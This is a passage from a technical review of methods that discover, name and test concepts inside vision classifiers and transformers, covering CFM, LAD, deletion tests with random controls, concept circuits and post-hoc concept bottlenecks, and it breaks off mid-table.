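CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder whose outputs share one space. If a concept's vector lies in that space, we can compare it with the vectors of many words and name the concept after the word with the highest cosine similarity. The Concept Foundation Model (*CFM*, Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) builds a dictionary this way from a frozen CLIP ViT-B/16.

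**Localising the tokens.** Schaffer and colleagues found that CLIP's ordinary patch tokens usually match the class name better on the background than on the object. CFM instead uses the value vectors from the last attention layer, which are more local but noisy. It smooths them by averaging each patch's vector with those of similar patches in the same image. To find similar patches, it uses a small convolutional layer trained on 1,000 photographs to reproduce the similarities between DINO's tokens.

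**Learning several levels of detail.** CFM fits a sparse autoencoder with 8,192 entries to these vectors, with an average of 12 active per patch. The entries come in six groups, from about 66 in the first to about 4,450 in the last. If m_g is the last entry of group g, the main training loss is

loss = Σ_g ‖z − (c₁d₁ + … + c_m_g d_m_g + b)‖²

The first group has to rebuild the token by itself, then the first two groups have to rebuild it together, and so on. So the early entries learn general concepts, and the later ones add detail. This design is called Matryoshka, after the nested dolls.

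Entry i is a parent of entry j if the patches where i is active account for at least 75% of j's total activation. For example, "ship boat" is a parent of "sailboat".

A later entry contains only what its parents left out, so its own vector can match the wrong word. Suppose, using invented numbers, that "potato" has the text vector (1, 0), "baked potato" has (0.8, 0.6) and "Inspiron", a laptop brand, has (−0.2, 0.98). If the parent entry is (1, 0), the entry for baked potatoes only needs to add (−0.2, 0.6). By itself, this vector has a cosine of 0.99 with "Inspiron" and 0.32 with "baked potato". Adding the parent gives (0.8, 0.6), which matches "baked potato" exactly. Wittenmayer and colleagues show this same mistake. To name an entry, their method adds all of its parents to its vector, weighted by how strongly and how often they accompany it, plus the decoder's offset.

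The candidate words come from lists of common English words, concrete words and phrases, and frequent terms in image captions. CFM puts each candidate into ten sentences as a noun, ten as a verb and ten as an adjective, averages each set, and keeps the best match. If CFM used only the noun sentences, it would tend to give actions and properties the names of objects.

### How good CFM's names are

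Wittenmayer and colleagues asked people to describe about 900 concepts in one or two words, after seeing five photographs for each with the active regions marked. CFM's names were significantly closer in meaning to these descriptions than names drawn at random from its own list. Random names are an easy baseline to beat, and the people saw only the strongest examples of each concept.

In a second test, GPT-5-mini judged whether the ten leading concepts for a photograph were present in it. It judged CFM's names to be correct 42.8 percentage points more often than random names from the same dictionary. The margins for two earlier CLIP dictionaries, MSAE and DN-CBM, were 26.2 and 20.4 points. GPT-5-mini was given the whole photograph, so a name could be counted as correct even if its concept map highlighted the wrong object.

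The parents may introduce errors into the names. Another model judged 1,000 parent-child pairs and found a clear direction in only 376, and its direction matched CFM's in 300 of those. Some of the parent vectors that CFM adds to a concept before naming it may therefore belong to something that merely appears in the same patches.

The names can be wrong in several ways. Some are close but not quite right, such as "accessory fruit". A texture or shape with no common word tends to get the name of an object that looks similar, and one such pattern was named "pigs knuckles". For "sun lounger", the related concepts made visual sense, but several of their names were too general.

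Smoothing the vectors made the concepts more consistent. Without smoothing, the score for marking the same part across photographs fell from 15.4 to 11.8 on PartImageNet, a dataset with outlined object parts. The overlap between parts and their best-matching concepts in each photograph hardly changed (43.4 against 43.2).

CFM can't directly name the concepts of another classifier, because that classifier's 768 dimensions have no fixed relation to CLIP's text vectors. We could pass the concept's example patches through CLIP, but this brings back the problems with examples and context.

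### LAD: names first, concepts second

Language-Anchored Decomposition (LAD), the method of Akash and colleagues, avoids naming finished concepts by starting from the names. It works on one class at a time:

1. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, proposes 25 visual concepts of two or three words each, without using the class name. For a cat, these might include "pointy ears" and "green eyes". Filters remove generic terms and near-duplicates.
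2. For every position in a grid, LAD draws a small red circle on the photograph and gives the result to CLIP. The similarity between this picture and "a photo of pointy ears" becomes the value of the "pointy ears" map at that position. A 7 by 7 grid needs 49 versions of each photograph.
3. LAD stacks the maps into a table S, with one row per position and one column per concept, and holds it fixed. It then fits only the concept vectors D to the frozen classifier's activations Z:

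   minimise ½‖Z − SD‖², with no negative numbers in D

4. For a new image, LAD keeps D and solves for the coefficients that best rebuild the classifier's activations. These coefficients are the final concept maps.

Fixing S makes the problem convex, so it has no poor local solutions, unlike ordinary factorisation. Concept 7 is also, by construction, "pointy ears" in every image of the class.

The last step is the weak point because it no longer uses CLIP. A concept named "ear" is a vector that was fitted to a CLIP map, and nothing forces that vector to be active only on ears in a new image. Akash and colleagues show that the concept scores change substantially between the CLIP maps and the final ones, and they interpret this as the classifier's own features determining which concepts remain. It could equally mean that some concepts no longer match their names. If a classifier relies on a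 watermark that the language model didn't propose, the fit still has to reconstruct the watermark's activations, and it may assign them to whichever named concept has a map that overlaps the watermark.

The method did well on convolutional networks. With ResNet34 and 500 ImageNet classes, the rebuilt activations always gave the same top class as the originals. The concept named "maple neck" marked the neck of the guitar in each photograph shown, which FACE's leading concept did not. LAD scored highest at restoring the prediction by inserting its leading concepts (0.973, against 0.952 for FACE). FACE scored highest at destroying the prediction by deleting them (0.939 against 0.902).

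When Akash and colleagues learned the maps instead of fixing them, LAD's deletion score fell to 0.507. They conclude that language steers the fit towards concepts that matter to the classifier. That holds for this factorisation, but FACE scored higher than LAD without using language, so a high score does not require names.

The names fitted less well on photographs of skin lesions. "Fluid filled" and "thin membrane" marked the rim of a lesion, and for most lesion types the concepts missed the interior, where a dermatologist would look for the diagnosis. The classifier here was also a convolutional network, so LAD's maps and names can disagree on models other than transformers.

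### LAD on ViT-B/16

Akash and colleagues then applied LAD to the second-to-last layer's patch tokens in ViT-B/16, with the same 500 classes and 25 concepts per class. They replaced the patch tokens with versions rebuilt from the concepts, left the class token as it was, and let the rest of the network finish:

| Test | ResNet34 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Same top class after rebuilding | 1.000 | 0.98 |
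| Insertion of leading concepts | 0.973 | 0.98 |
| Deletion of leading concepts | 0.902 | 0.02 |

They take the first two scores as evidence that the concepts rebuild the tokens well. But the untouched class token, which they partly blame for the third score, could explain all three. If it already contains most of the information the head uses, the prediction will stay the same whether the concepts are good, bad or absent. Repeating the test with random vectors in place of D would show how much of the 0.98 comes from the concepts.

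The reconstruction may also have been poor. Akash and colleagues ran LAD on the transformer without modification. LAD, like CRAFT, allows no negative numbers in the coefficients or concept vectors, so it can't reproduce the tokens' negative entries.

The concept maps are stronger evidence of a problem. For a crocodile, the "cold blooded" map marked the surrounding rock and water. The "large ears" map covered an elephant's whole head and its outline, and the maps for a bear's "hunting stance" and "playful cubs" spread over the entire frame. The concepts that were still localised had a clear colour or texture, such as "yellow peel" and "ripe fruit" on a banana.

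Some of these names are unfair tests of LAD, because being cold-blooded has no location in a photograph and a stance involves the whole animal. But LAD failed on "large ears", which is a fair test.

### Whether patch-based discovery transfers to transformers

Akash and colleagues conclude that methods for finding concepts in spatial features do not readily transfer to transformers. They recommend using the class token's attention instead of the patch tokens. NAVE, from 2024, clusters the features of both convolutional networks and transformers, although Akash and colleagues say that no existing method of this kind was designed for both.

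Methods designed for patch tokens give much better results. *DisParQ* (Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) learned 1,024 concepts from a frozen DINOv2, without labels or text. It picks 16 concepts for each image and assigns every location to exactly one of them. A separate code records how each concept looks in that image, so different kinds of wheel can share one "wheel" concept. A small decoder then predicts DINOv2's class token from this description alone.

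They tested whether they could use the concepts to find the same part in different photographs. For a given object part in PartImageNet, the closest match in another image showed the same part 79.7% of the time, compared with 48.6% for PatchSAE's design fitted to the same model. In a separate study, 120 people matched a concept to the correct region out of four 69% of the time, compared with 53% for CFM's concepts and 25% for guessing. CFM uses CLIP instead of DINOv2, so the comparison with CFM doesn't isolate the effect of the method. But the concepts clearly marked recognisable parts, which LAD's concepts mostly failed to do on ViT-B/16.

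This is enough to reject the general conclusion, but a narrower one about classifiers trained only on labels may still be true. DINOv2's training includes a loss on the patch tokens, and CFM uses DINO's similarities to smooth CLIP's vectors. A label-trained classifier with a class token has neither advantage. NAVE's results for such models were mixed. Schaffer and colleagues' patch scores did separate objects from their surroundings in a label-trained ViT-B/16, but this doesn't show that its tokens separate ears from a head.

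A fairer test of LAD would allow negative numbers in the concept vectors and use a transformer that is trained on labels and averages its patch tokens. The rebuilt tokens would then determine the whole prediction, and the vocabulary could be limited to parts, colours and textures that can be located in the image.

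## Testing whether the classifier uses a concept

A dictionary entry can have a clear concept map and a fitting name, such as "beak", and still have no effect on whether the classifier predicts "albatross". To test for an effect, we have to change the concept inside the network and measure the change in the class score. This is easy to get wrong in a vision transformer, because the class token may already contain evidence of the concept by the time we remove the concept from the patches.

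### Four measures that can disagree

Papers on concept discovery report several kinds of score, which answer different questions:

| Question | Measure |
|---|---|
| Do the concepts reconstruct the tokens? | Share of the tokens' variance that the rebuilt tokens explain |
| Do they predict the classifier's label? | Accuracy, on new images, of a linear classifier that gets only the concept strengths |
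| Does removing them change the output? | Fall in the class score, compared with the fall for random concepts of equal size |
| Do people recognise them? | How often people pick out a true example of the concept, compared with guessing |

Reconstructing patch tokens well doesn't guarantee the right prediction. Suppose the tokens vary mostly with brightness (a variance of 99) and slightly with stripes (a variance of 1), and the zebra score depends only on stripes. A dictionary with a single brightness entry explains 99% of the variance, but the classifier gives every photograph the same zebra score when it uses the rebuilt tokens.

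*Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues, 2026) tested this on CLIP. A transcoder is a sparse dictionary that learns to reproduce the output of a layer's small two-layer network from that network's input. The cross-layer version also uses the codes from earlier layers. Their transcoders mostly explained 89% to 95% of the variance. Replacing the real outputs with the rebuilt ones preserved accuracy mainly in the later layers, or when they replaced only the class token's outputs. In some cases accuracy rose, which means that some predictions changed and the transcoders didn't fully reproduce the classifier's behavior.

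A concept can also predict the label without affecting it. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, fine-tuned a ViT-B/32 to count black shapes on a grid. They then used activation patching: they ran two images with different counts through the model, copied a token from one run into the same layer of the other, and let the network finish. In the last layers, a linear classifier predicted the count from a single object's token with over 90% accuracy, but copying that token no longer changed the model's answer. In the middle layers, the linear classifier was much less accurate, yet copying the token of an object present in both images could change the answer from one to two. The images were artificial and the researchers patched only 20 pairs, but the result shows that a linear classifier's accuracy can overstate or understate a token's effect.

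Whether people can interpret a concept is a separate question from whether the classifier uses it. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) asked 16 non-experts to rate a mixture of sparse autoencoder entries and single neurons, without telling them which was which. The raters found the entries easier to interpret than the neurons at every layer, but less so in the middle layers, where some entries responded to things like the gap between two objects. In *Why Fake?*, Vanian, Doumanoglou and Zarpalas (2026) extracted 16 concepts from a convolutional detector of faked faces. A person could probably recognise two of them, one mostly covering hair and the other mostly covering the background, but neither had much effect on the detector's output.

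The tests also have to use the same model. *ConEx* (2026) reports concept deletion scores for two vision transformers, but its tests with people used only a ResNet.

Finally, some removal tests can't fail because they don't rerun the classifier. *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (2026) rewrites CLIP's score as a sum of concept contributions, subtracts the largest ones, and reports how much the score falls. That drop always equals the amount subtracted, even if CLIP doesn't use those concepts. To test whether CLIP uses a concept, the concept has to be removed inside the classifier and the score recomputed.

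### Why late deletions find so little

Suppose a photograph has a class score of 10, and 9 of those points are already in the class token before the last block, so only 1 can still come from the patches. Deleting a concept that accounts for half of the remaining patch evidence lowers the score by 0.5. Deleting the same share at an earlier layer, when 6 points are still in the patches, lowers it by 3. The concept is equally important in both cases, but the late deletion makes it look less important.

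Real scores don't divide this neatly, but the effect is easy to demonstrate. In *Later Is Better*, Cha, Yoon and Lee (2026) merged similar patch tokens to make vision transformers faster. In DeiT-S, which classifies from the class token, merging patches after the last attention step left every class score unchanged in 300 noisy images. The same merge changed scores by at most 0.076 in layer 10, but by up to 5.5 in layer 1, where it also altered 29% of the predictions. In a model that classifies from the average of its patch tokens, even the last-layer merge had an effect.

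LAD's deletion score of 0.02 on ViT-B/16 came from the second-to-last layer, so it can't tell us whether the classifier uses LAD's concepts.

Deleting a concept in an early layer can instead exaggerate how much the classifier uses it. Cha and colleagues added random noise to every patch token, scaled to a tenth of the token's length. The final class token changed by about 6% on average when the noise entered in the first four layers and 2.5% when it entered in the last four. Some of the larger effect of an early deletion therefore comes from any disturbance having more layers to grow through, whatever we delete.

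Training a linear classifier on the class token isn't enough to locate the evidence either. In the counting model, such a classifier was over 90% accurate by the middle layers, but replacing the class token changed the answer only in the final layers, possibly because attention was still updating it from the patches until then. *Artifacts and Attention Sinks* (2025) found that in the middle layers of CLIP ViT-L/14, the class token held less information about the image's class than ordinary patch tokens did, and that it overtook them only near the end. The middle layers are therefore a sensible place to start, though the best layer will differ between models.

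### A deletion test for class-token models

These results suggest the following procedure:

1. At each layer in turn, replace all ordinary patch tokens with the average patch token from many images, run the remaining layers, and record how far the class score falls. This is roughly the most that any concept in the patches could cost at that layer. Choose the latest layer where the fall is still large.
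2. Fit the dictionary to the tokens from that layer.
3. Remove one concept from the patch tokens, leaving everything else in them unchanged.
4. Run all the later layers again, so that the class token gathers its information from the edited patches.
5. Repeat with random concepts of equal size at the same layer.

In the example, the maximum fall would be 1 before the last block and 6 at the earlier layer. Dividing each observed fall by its maximum gives 0.5 / 1 and 3 / 6, so the concept accounts for half of the available evidence at both layers. The choice of layer still matters because a little noise can distort the result badly when the maximum is small.

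The second step is necessary because a dictionary describes only the layer it was fitted to. An entry for beaks from layer 11 may have no counterpart in layer 7, where the evidence could still be in separate entries for colour and shape. We can test the layer 7 entries, but the result may not apply to the beak entry.

For the third step, let c_k be the concept's coefficient at a patch, m_k its average over many images, and d_k its dictionary entry. The edited token is

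z′ = z − (c_k − m_k) d_k

Editing the original token sets the concept to its average level and keeps the part of the token that the dictionary failed to reconstruct. Suppose the token is (0.9, 1.1, 2.3), the dictionary rebuilds it as (0.9, 1.1, 2.0), and the edit subtracts 1.1 times the concept's entry, (0, 1, 1). The concept's average level is zero, so this removes it entirely. Editing the original token gives (0.9, 0, 1.2). Editing the rebuilt token gives (0.9, 0, 0.9), which mixes the effect of removing the concept with the effect of the reconstruction error.

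After the fourth step, the class token still contains the information it received before the chosen layer. If the dictionary also covers class tokens, we can run a second version of the test that removes the concept from the class token too. A large difference between the two results means that much of the concept's information had already moved to the class token.

We should leave high-norm tokens, the class token and any registers unedited in the main test. If a concept's map happens to cover high-norm tokens, deleting those patches can change the prediction for reasons unrelated to what the concept depicts. *Token Pruning Needs a Protected Sink Token* removed about 90% of the patches from SigLIP 2 halfway through the network, in many random trials. The prediction stayed the same in 8.7% of trials. Keeping the five tokens with the highest norms raised this to 36.6%, while keeping five random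 tokens raised it only to 11.7%.

We can store the tokens at the chosen layer and start every trial from there, which keeps the compute manageable. At layer 6 of 12, a thousand trials take about as much compute as 500 full runs of the classifier.

It's better to record the class score than the predicted class. If the correct class scores 10 and the runner-up 6, a fall of 3 in the correct class's score is substantial but doesn't change the prediction. We should also record the other classes' scores, since a concept that lowers every class's score equally doesn't favour any class.

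### Random concepts of equal size

A large drop in accuracy after removing concepts means little without a comparison. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tested a model built to predict from concepts. Removing the most important concepts reduced accuracy to 7.58%, while removing the same number of random concepts that also supported the prediction reduced it to 27.24%. The most important concepts mattered more, but much of the drop came from removing so many useful ones.

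Matching the number of concepts isn't enough, because one strong concept can change a token more than ten weak ones. A fair control should also change the tokens by about the same distance. For concept k, the distance over all patches of an image is

size_k = ‖d_k‖ × √(Σ_j (c_jk − m_k)²)

where j runs over the patches.

D'Amicantonio and Bondarev (2026), in *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector*, described each video as a graph of agents, actions and outcomes, then regenerated the video's features with parts of the graph missing. Removing the chains that led to an outcome changed the scores of all six detectors far more than removing the same number of random nodes, although both changed the features by about the same distance. The check also showed that training the feature generator to make the edited versions differ was a bad design, because the detectors' scores then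 followed the size of the change instead of its meaning.

The random concepts must also be active in the image. Deleting concepts that are already at zero changes nothing, which makes the comparison too easy, as with PatchSAE's random entries.

With 99 random deletions per concept, we can calculate

p = (1 + number of random deletions with at least as large a fall) / 100

Suppose deleting "beak" lowers the score by 3, and 20 of the random deletions lower it by 3 or more. Then p = 0.21, and we have no good evidence that deleting "beak" lowers the score more than a random deletion does. If we test 100 concepts, about five will have p ≤ 0.05 by chance, so it's worth retesting the concepts that pass on a second set of images.

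### Concept circuits

Deleting one concept at a time can miss concepts that work together or substitute for each other. Chen, Li and Peng (September 2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, studied groups of concepts in CLIP, DINO and a supervised vision transformer. They call each group a concept circuit, a graph whose nodes are concepts in different layers and whose links show how strongly one concept affects another. For a single image, they calculate a link's strength by multiplying the earlier concept's activation by the gradient of the later concept's activation with respect to it, then summing the products over all token positions. They keep the strongest nodes and links.

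Let m(C) be the class score when every concept outside circuit C is set to its average. Let m(G) be the score with all concepts left alone and m(∅) the score with all of them set to their averages. Then

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

Completeness applies the same formula to the model with the circuit removed and everything else kept. A lower score is better, despite the name. If the full score is 10, the score with no concepts is 2, and the circuit alone gives 8, faithfulness is (8 − 2) / (10 − 2) = 0.75. If removing the circuit leaves a score of 4, completeness is (4 − 2) / (10 − 2) = 0.25.

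We need to measure both faithfulness and completeness because networks often store the same evidence twice. If a circuit contains one of two sufficient copies, it can reproduce the full score by itself and get a faithfulness of 1. But removing the circuit leaves the other copy, so completeness is also 1, which is the worst result.

Chen and colleagues used 50 ImageNet classes to compare circuits made from cross-layer transcoders with circuits made from sparse autoencoders of the same size and sparsity. The transcoder circuits were more faithful and more complete in all three models. On CLIP, their average advantage was 24.4% for faithfulness and 22.1% for completeness.

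They also built general circuits for each class from the transcoders' weights and from how often concepts were active together. They then removed the ten concepts with the strongest links and measured accuracy:

| Model | Nothing removed | Ten random concepts | Ten chosen by joint activity alone | Ten from the circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 60% | 66% | 50% | 22% |
| DINO | 76% | 73% | 72% | 62% |
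| Supervised transformer | 70% | 66% | 62% | 44% |

The circuit's concepts mattered most in every model, and choosing concepts by joint activity alone worked much less well. The result for DINO was weaker, only 11 points below the random control.

The random control may have been too weak, since the researchers don't say whether these random concepts were active. In another experiment, on pictures of waterbirds with land backgrounds, they drew random concepts from the highly active ones. CLIP's accuracy was 48% before any removal, 22% after removing random active concepts, and 71% after removing the background concepts that the circuits identified. Removing active concepts at random can therefore change accuracy by 26 points. Since that change was a drop, the rise to 71% is more convincing.

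The advantage of transcoders over sparse autoencoders is less certain, because the method of selecting a circuit also makes a large difference. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* used only sparse autoencoders. For a supervised transformer, a simple selection method gave a faithfulness of 64.9%, averaged over circuit sizes. The same dictionaries reached 94.1% when the researchers selected concepts by their links to those already chosen and corrected the noisy gradients. Random circuits scored 30.2%. The two studies' scores aren't directly comparable, but better selection might narrow the gap that Chen and colleagues found.

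Completeness separates good circuits from random ones less clearly. It was 99.6% for the best circuits and 78.1% for random ones, reported as one minus the score so that higher is better.

Transcoders also describe the small two-layer networks and represent attention only indirectly, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. This limits their use here, because attention moves the evidence from the patches to the class token. Sparse autoencoders fitted to full tokens at least include what attention has added.

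### Comparing concepts with annotations

People have already labelled many photographs with the things they show. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues used such labels in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (June 2026) to check whether entries correspond to attributes like a striped belly.

They treat an entry as simply on or off in each image and compare it with the labels by the F1 score, which combines two fractions. Suppose 80 birds have striped bellies, and an entry is active for 50 birds, 40 of them striped. Its precision is 40 / 50 = 0.8, its recall is 40 / 80 = 0.5, and

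F1 = 2 × 0.8 × 0.5 / (0.8 + 0.5) ≈ 0.62

If a second entry is active for 30 of the remaining striped birds and 10 others, the two together cover 70 striped birds out of 90, and the F1 score rises to about 0.82. The method therefore adds entries one at a time, up to three in the main tests, as long as the score improves. Because a larger dictionary will match more labels by chance, the researchers subtract the score of an untrained autoencoder of the same size.

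An entry can still match a label for the wrong reason, for example if it responds to a background that striped birds share. Klotz and colleagues therefore used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differ in one attribute, such as a plain or a striped belly, and checked the results by hand. The matched entries should switch on when the attribute appears and off when it disappears. Their score is

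TAPAScore = (average change for the added attribute) − (average change for the removed attribute)

where each change is 1 if the matched entries switch on, −1 if they switch off, and 0 otherwise.

The two scores sometimes diverged. For top-k autoencoders fitted to CLIP's vectors for bird photographs, the match with the labels improved up to a dictionary of 2,048 entries, while the response to edited pictures peaked at a much smaller size and then fell sharply. The researchers recommend moderate dictionary sizes, but they tested only whole-image vectors, with dictionaries of 128 to 4,096 entries, so the best size for patch tokens could be quite different.

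The sanity checks are useful for any dictionary. Both scores dropped clearly for an untrained autoencoder and for random activations. But a common score for whether each entry has a single meaning hardly changed, and another existing measure rated the untrained autoencoder above the trained ones.

The test so far checks whether an entry represents the attribute, but it doesn't involve the classifier's predictions, and the classifier may ignore that entry. We can extend the test by running each pair of pictures through the frozen classifier. If replacing a striped belly with a plain one lowers the class score by 2.5, and deleting the "stripes" concept from the original lowers it by about as much, the two results support each other.

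### Tokens the classifier has never encountered

After a deletion, the later layers may receive tokens unlike any in training, and this alone may lower the score even if the concept was irrelevant. D'Amicantonio and Bondarev describe two earlier attempts to address this problem when parts of the input are deleted. ROAR retrains the model on the edited images, which separates importance from unfamiliarity but means testing a different classifier. ROAD instead fills the gaps with plausible content, because the shape of the deleted area can reveal the class.

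Setting a concept's coefficient to its average is usually safer than setting it to zero, particularly if the concept is rarely absent. The result is suspect if the edited tokens are much further from their nearest real tokens than real tokens usually are from their nearest neighbours. It also helps to remove the concept a quarter at a time, because a score that holds steady and then collapses at the last step may mean that the tokens have become unrealistic.

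Another test swaps concepts between real images. Vanian and colleagues took the part of one image's activations that their concepts didn't describe and added the concept strengths of a second image. The detector's prediction then matched its prediction for the second image in 87.34% of cases. This is good evidence that the concepts jointly carry most of what the detector uses, although with only two classes, many swaps would match by chance. They also corrected 99.8% of misclassified images by adding or removing chosen concepts. This is weaker evidence, because correcting a prediction this way doesn't show what caused the mistake.

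Damaged tokens are less likely to produce a change that was specifically predicted. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* found an entry for graffiti that contributed to the class "freight car", a link that Chen and colleagues found with a different method. Removing misleading entries like this one for seven classes made the model better at distinguishing pictures with only the misleading feature from pictures of the actual class, raising its score from 0.854 to 0.904 (1 is perfect). Overall accuracy barely changed, from 84.9% to 84.8%. General damage to the tokens would probably have lowered both the score and the accuracy.

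### Stability under image changes and refits

PACE's stability score compares whole images with slightly altered copies. We can test concept maps the same way by brightening the image, adding mild noise or shifting it by one patch. If a beak shifts by 16 pixels, it should shift by one patch in its map, so we have to move the map back before comparing. If the alteration changes the prediction, a different explanation may be correct, so we should score those images separately.

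When images are altered, the effect of deleting a concept needs to be compared with new random controls run on those images. Cha and colleagues found that early noise changed the class token by about 6% on clean photographs, but by 7.4% to 9.2% on photographs with heavy noise, blur, fog or compression. A concept can therefore appear more important in a foggy picture because the network is more sensitive to every change.

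To refit the dictionary, we train it again from an independent random start, then look for each entry's counterpart. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) calculates the cosine between every pair of entries and counts an entry as reproduced if its best match exceeds 0.7. We should make this test stricter by keeping the cosine's sign when concepts can only be absent or present in a positive amount, because opposite directions are then different concepts. We should also match entries one to one, so that a single broad entry can't count as the counterpart of several.

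Even a concept that makes sense to people may not reappear when the fitting is repeated. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found a large group of stable entries in language models and a smaller group of unstable ones, some of which had plausible explanations. It found few stable entries in a network with random weights. Running the same control on a vision transformer would show how much agreement the fitting method produces by itself.

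Better fitting can increase agreement between runs. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) replaced the autoencoder's single encoding step with a separate optimisation for each token. Across four vision and language settings, agreement between runs was 17.6% higher for dictionary entries and 35.9% higher for coefficients than the average of six sparse autoencoders.

If an entry splits in two after a refit, the concept may still be real. We can delete both new entries together and check whether the class score falls by about as much as it did when we deleted the original entry.

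### Accepting or rejecting a concept

*ConceptSMILE* (2026) found that faithfulness in medical images varied from concept to concept, so an average score for the dictionary isn't enough. This checklist applies to one concept and one class, with images that we didn't use to fit the dictionary:

1. **Can the test detect anything?** Replace all ordinary patch tokens at the chosen layer with their average. If the class score hardly falls, move to an earlier layer. Don't reject a concept on the basis of a deletion that couldn't have worked.
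2. **Does removal matter?** Delete the concept, recompute the class token, and compare the fall with at least 99 random deletions of active concepts with equal size. If the concept doesn't stand out on two sets of images, reject the claim that it is especially important to the prediction.
3. **Is the effect specific?** Check that the class score falls relative to the scores of other classes. If all of them fall together, suspect general damage.
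4. **Does a realistic change agree?** Edit the image or swap the concept with one from another image. If the score moves in the opposite direction, treat the deletion result as unresolved.
5. **Is it stable?** Repeat the test with slightly altered images and at least two independent refits. If neither the entry nor a small group of replacements has a similar effect, reject the concept as a product of the fit.
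6. **Do people recognise it?** Show people examples with strong and moderate activation, mixed with examples of other concepts. If they do no better than guessing, remove the name but keep the numbered concept if it passed the other tests.

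## What is gained and lost by not retraining

The methods so far leave the classifier's weights unchanged, so the classifier keeps its accuracy and the explanation describes the model that people use. But the classifier's patch tokens may not be local or easy to interpret, because ordinary training doesn't require them to be. Retraining can keep each token's information within its own patch, or tie concepts to human annotations, but the explanation then describes a different model.

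### Five options

| Option | What you train | Data needed | Does it explain the deployed model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters from one image set | Cluster centres | Unlabelled images | Yes |
| A dictionary for each class | One dictionary per class | Images of each class | Yes |
| A shared dictionary | One dictionary | Images from all classes | Yes |
| A new head on the frozen network | The new head, and sometimes concept detectors | Class labels, and often concept labels | Only the part below the head |
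| A retrained model | Most or all of the weights | The labelled training set, sometimes with concept annotations | Only if the new model replaces the old one |

Even in the first three rows, an explanation based on rebuilt tokens describes only an approximation of the prediction.

The last two options produce a new classifier. This is fine if the new classifier will make the decisions, but misleading if someone explains the new classifier and draws conclusions about the old one.

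### KMEx: prototypes in place of the head

Gautam, Boubekki and colleagues (2023), in *Prototypical Self-Explainable Models Without Re-training*, introduced KMEx, an early way to convert a trained classifier without touching its encoder (everything below the head). It has two steps:

1. Run the training images through the encoder to get one vector per image. Cluster each class's vectors with k-means and keep the centres as the class's prototypes.
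2. Remove the head, and give each new image the class of its nearest prototype.

KMEx explains a prediction by showing the training photographs closest to that prototype, with a heat map of the regions that made the new image similar.

In tests with a ResNet34 on seven image datasets, mostly with five prototypes per class, accuracy stayed within 0.3 points of the original model's. Every prototype was the nearest one for at least some training images. In ProtoPNet, an older prototype model that needs its own training, 16% to 70% of the prototypes were never the nearest, so a reader would be studying concepts the model didn't use.

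Similar accuracy doesn't guarantee the same predictions. On CIFAR-10, the original model misclassified 14.4% of images and KMEx misclassified 14.7%. If the two sets of errors had no images in common, the models would disagree on 29.1% of the dataset. The true figure is probably much lower because the models share an encoder, but it is worth measuring.

KMEx can disagree with the original head because its distances include every dimension, even those the original head doesn't use. Suppose the encoder outputs two numbers, brightness and stripes, and the original head predicts "zebra" when stripes exceed 0.5, whatever the brightness. The prototypes are (4, 1) for zebras and (0, 0) for horses. A dark zebra at (1, 1) has a squared distance of 9 from the zebra prototype and 2 from the horse prototype, so KMEx predicts "horse" while the original head predicts "zebra".

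Gautam and colleagues acknowledge that KMEx produces another model. In the main experiments, its prototypes represent whole images, so they can show a typical bird but can't isolate a beak.

### Concept bottlenecks and their accuracy

A post-hoc concept bottleneck also keeps the encoder. It trains detectors for named concepts on the encoder's output, then trains a new head that receives only the concept scores. The detectors' training labels come from a separate annotated image collection or from a model such as CLIP, which labels the classifier's own training images.

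Hu, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Vision Concept Transformers for Medical Diagnosis*, compared two kinds of bottleneck with an ordinary vision transformer. The label-free kind uses CLIP to learn its concepts. The last column is their own model, VCT, whose head receives the encoder's original features as well as the concept scores:

| Images | Ordinary transformer | Label-free bottleneck | Post-hoc bottleneck | VCT |
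|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | 99.13% | 93.61% | 97.60% | 99.00% |
| Lung CT scans | 81.62% | 79.75% | 76.26% | 80.62% |
| Blood cells | 97.05% | 94.97% | 94.83% | 96.21% |
| Retinal scans | 99.70% | 97.50% | 98.60% | 99.10% |

The bottlenecks reduced accuracy by 1.1 to 5.5 percentage points. On skin lesions, the label-free bottleneck raised errors from about 9 to 64 per 1,000 images.

VCT recovers most of the accuracy, but its prediction no longer has to go through the concepts. If z is the encoder's output and P the matrix of concept detectors, the class scores, leaving out constants, are

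W₁z + W₂Pz = (W₁ + W₂P)z

This is a linear head on the original features. The concept scores add no information beyond what z contains, so a head that didn't use them could be just as accurate. VCT's accuracy is therefore not evidence that its predictions depend on the concepts.

### Random concepts do almost as well

Even a strict bottleneck can be accurate without meaningful concepts. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) replaced the concept detectors with random directions. As they added more directions, accuracy on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, approached that of the original classifier. Bottlenecks of the same size with real concept detectors were only slightly more accurate.

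A trained head can recover the encoder's original features from random "concept" scores and classify from those features, whatever names we give the scores. Suppose the encoder outputs (a, b) = (3, 1), and two random concepts compute 2a + b = 7 and a − b = 2. Solving the two equations gives back a = 3 and b = 1, and the head can learn to do the same. If an encoder's outputs vary along only m directions, m random scores are generally enough to recover them exactly.

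The same problem affects tests that predict the classifier's label from concept strengths, including PACE's faithfulness test. Using the same number of random concepts would be a useful control there too.

To check the detectors themselves, Schmalwasser and colleagues used artificial pictures of shapes with known colours and textures, in 36 classes. They compared two heads. One learned from the bottleneck's scores as usual. The other used the correct rule for turning true concepts into classes, so it could work only if the scores meant what their names said. These are some of the results:

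| Source of the concept labels | Concept accuracy on the task's images | Accuracy with the trained head | Accuracy with the correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, the task's own images | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Labels with 25% random errors, the task's own images | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| True labels, very different images | 77% | 100% | 21% |
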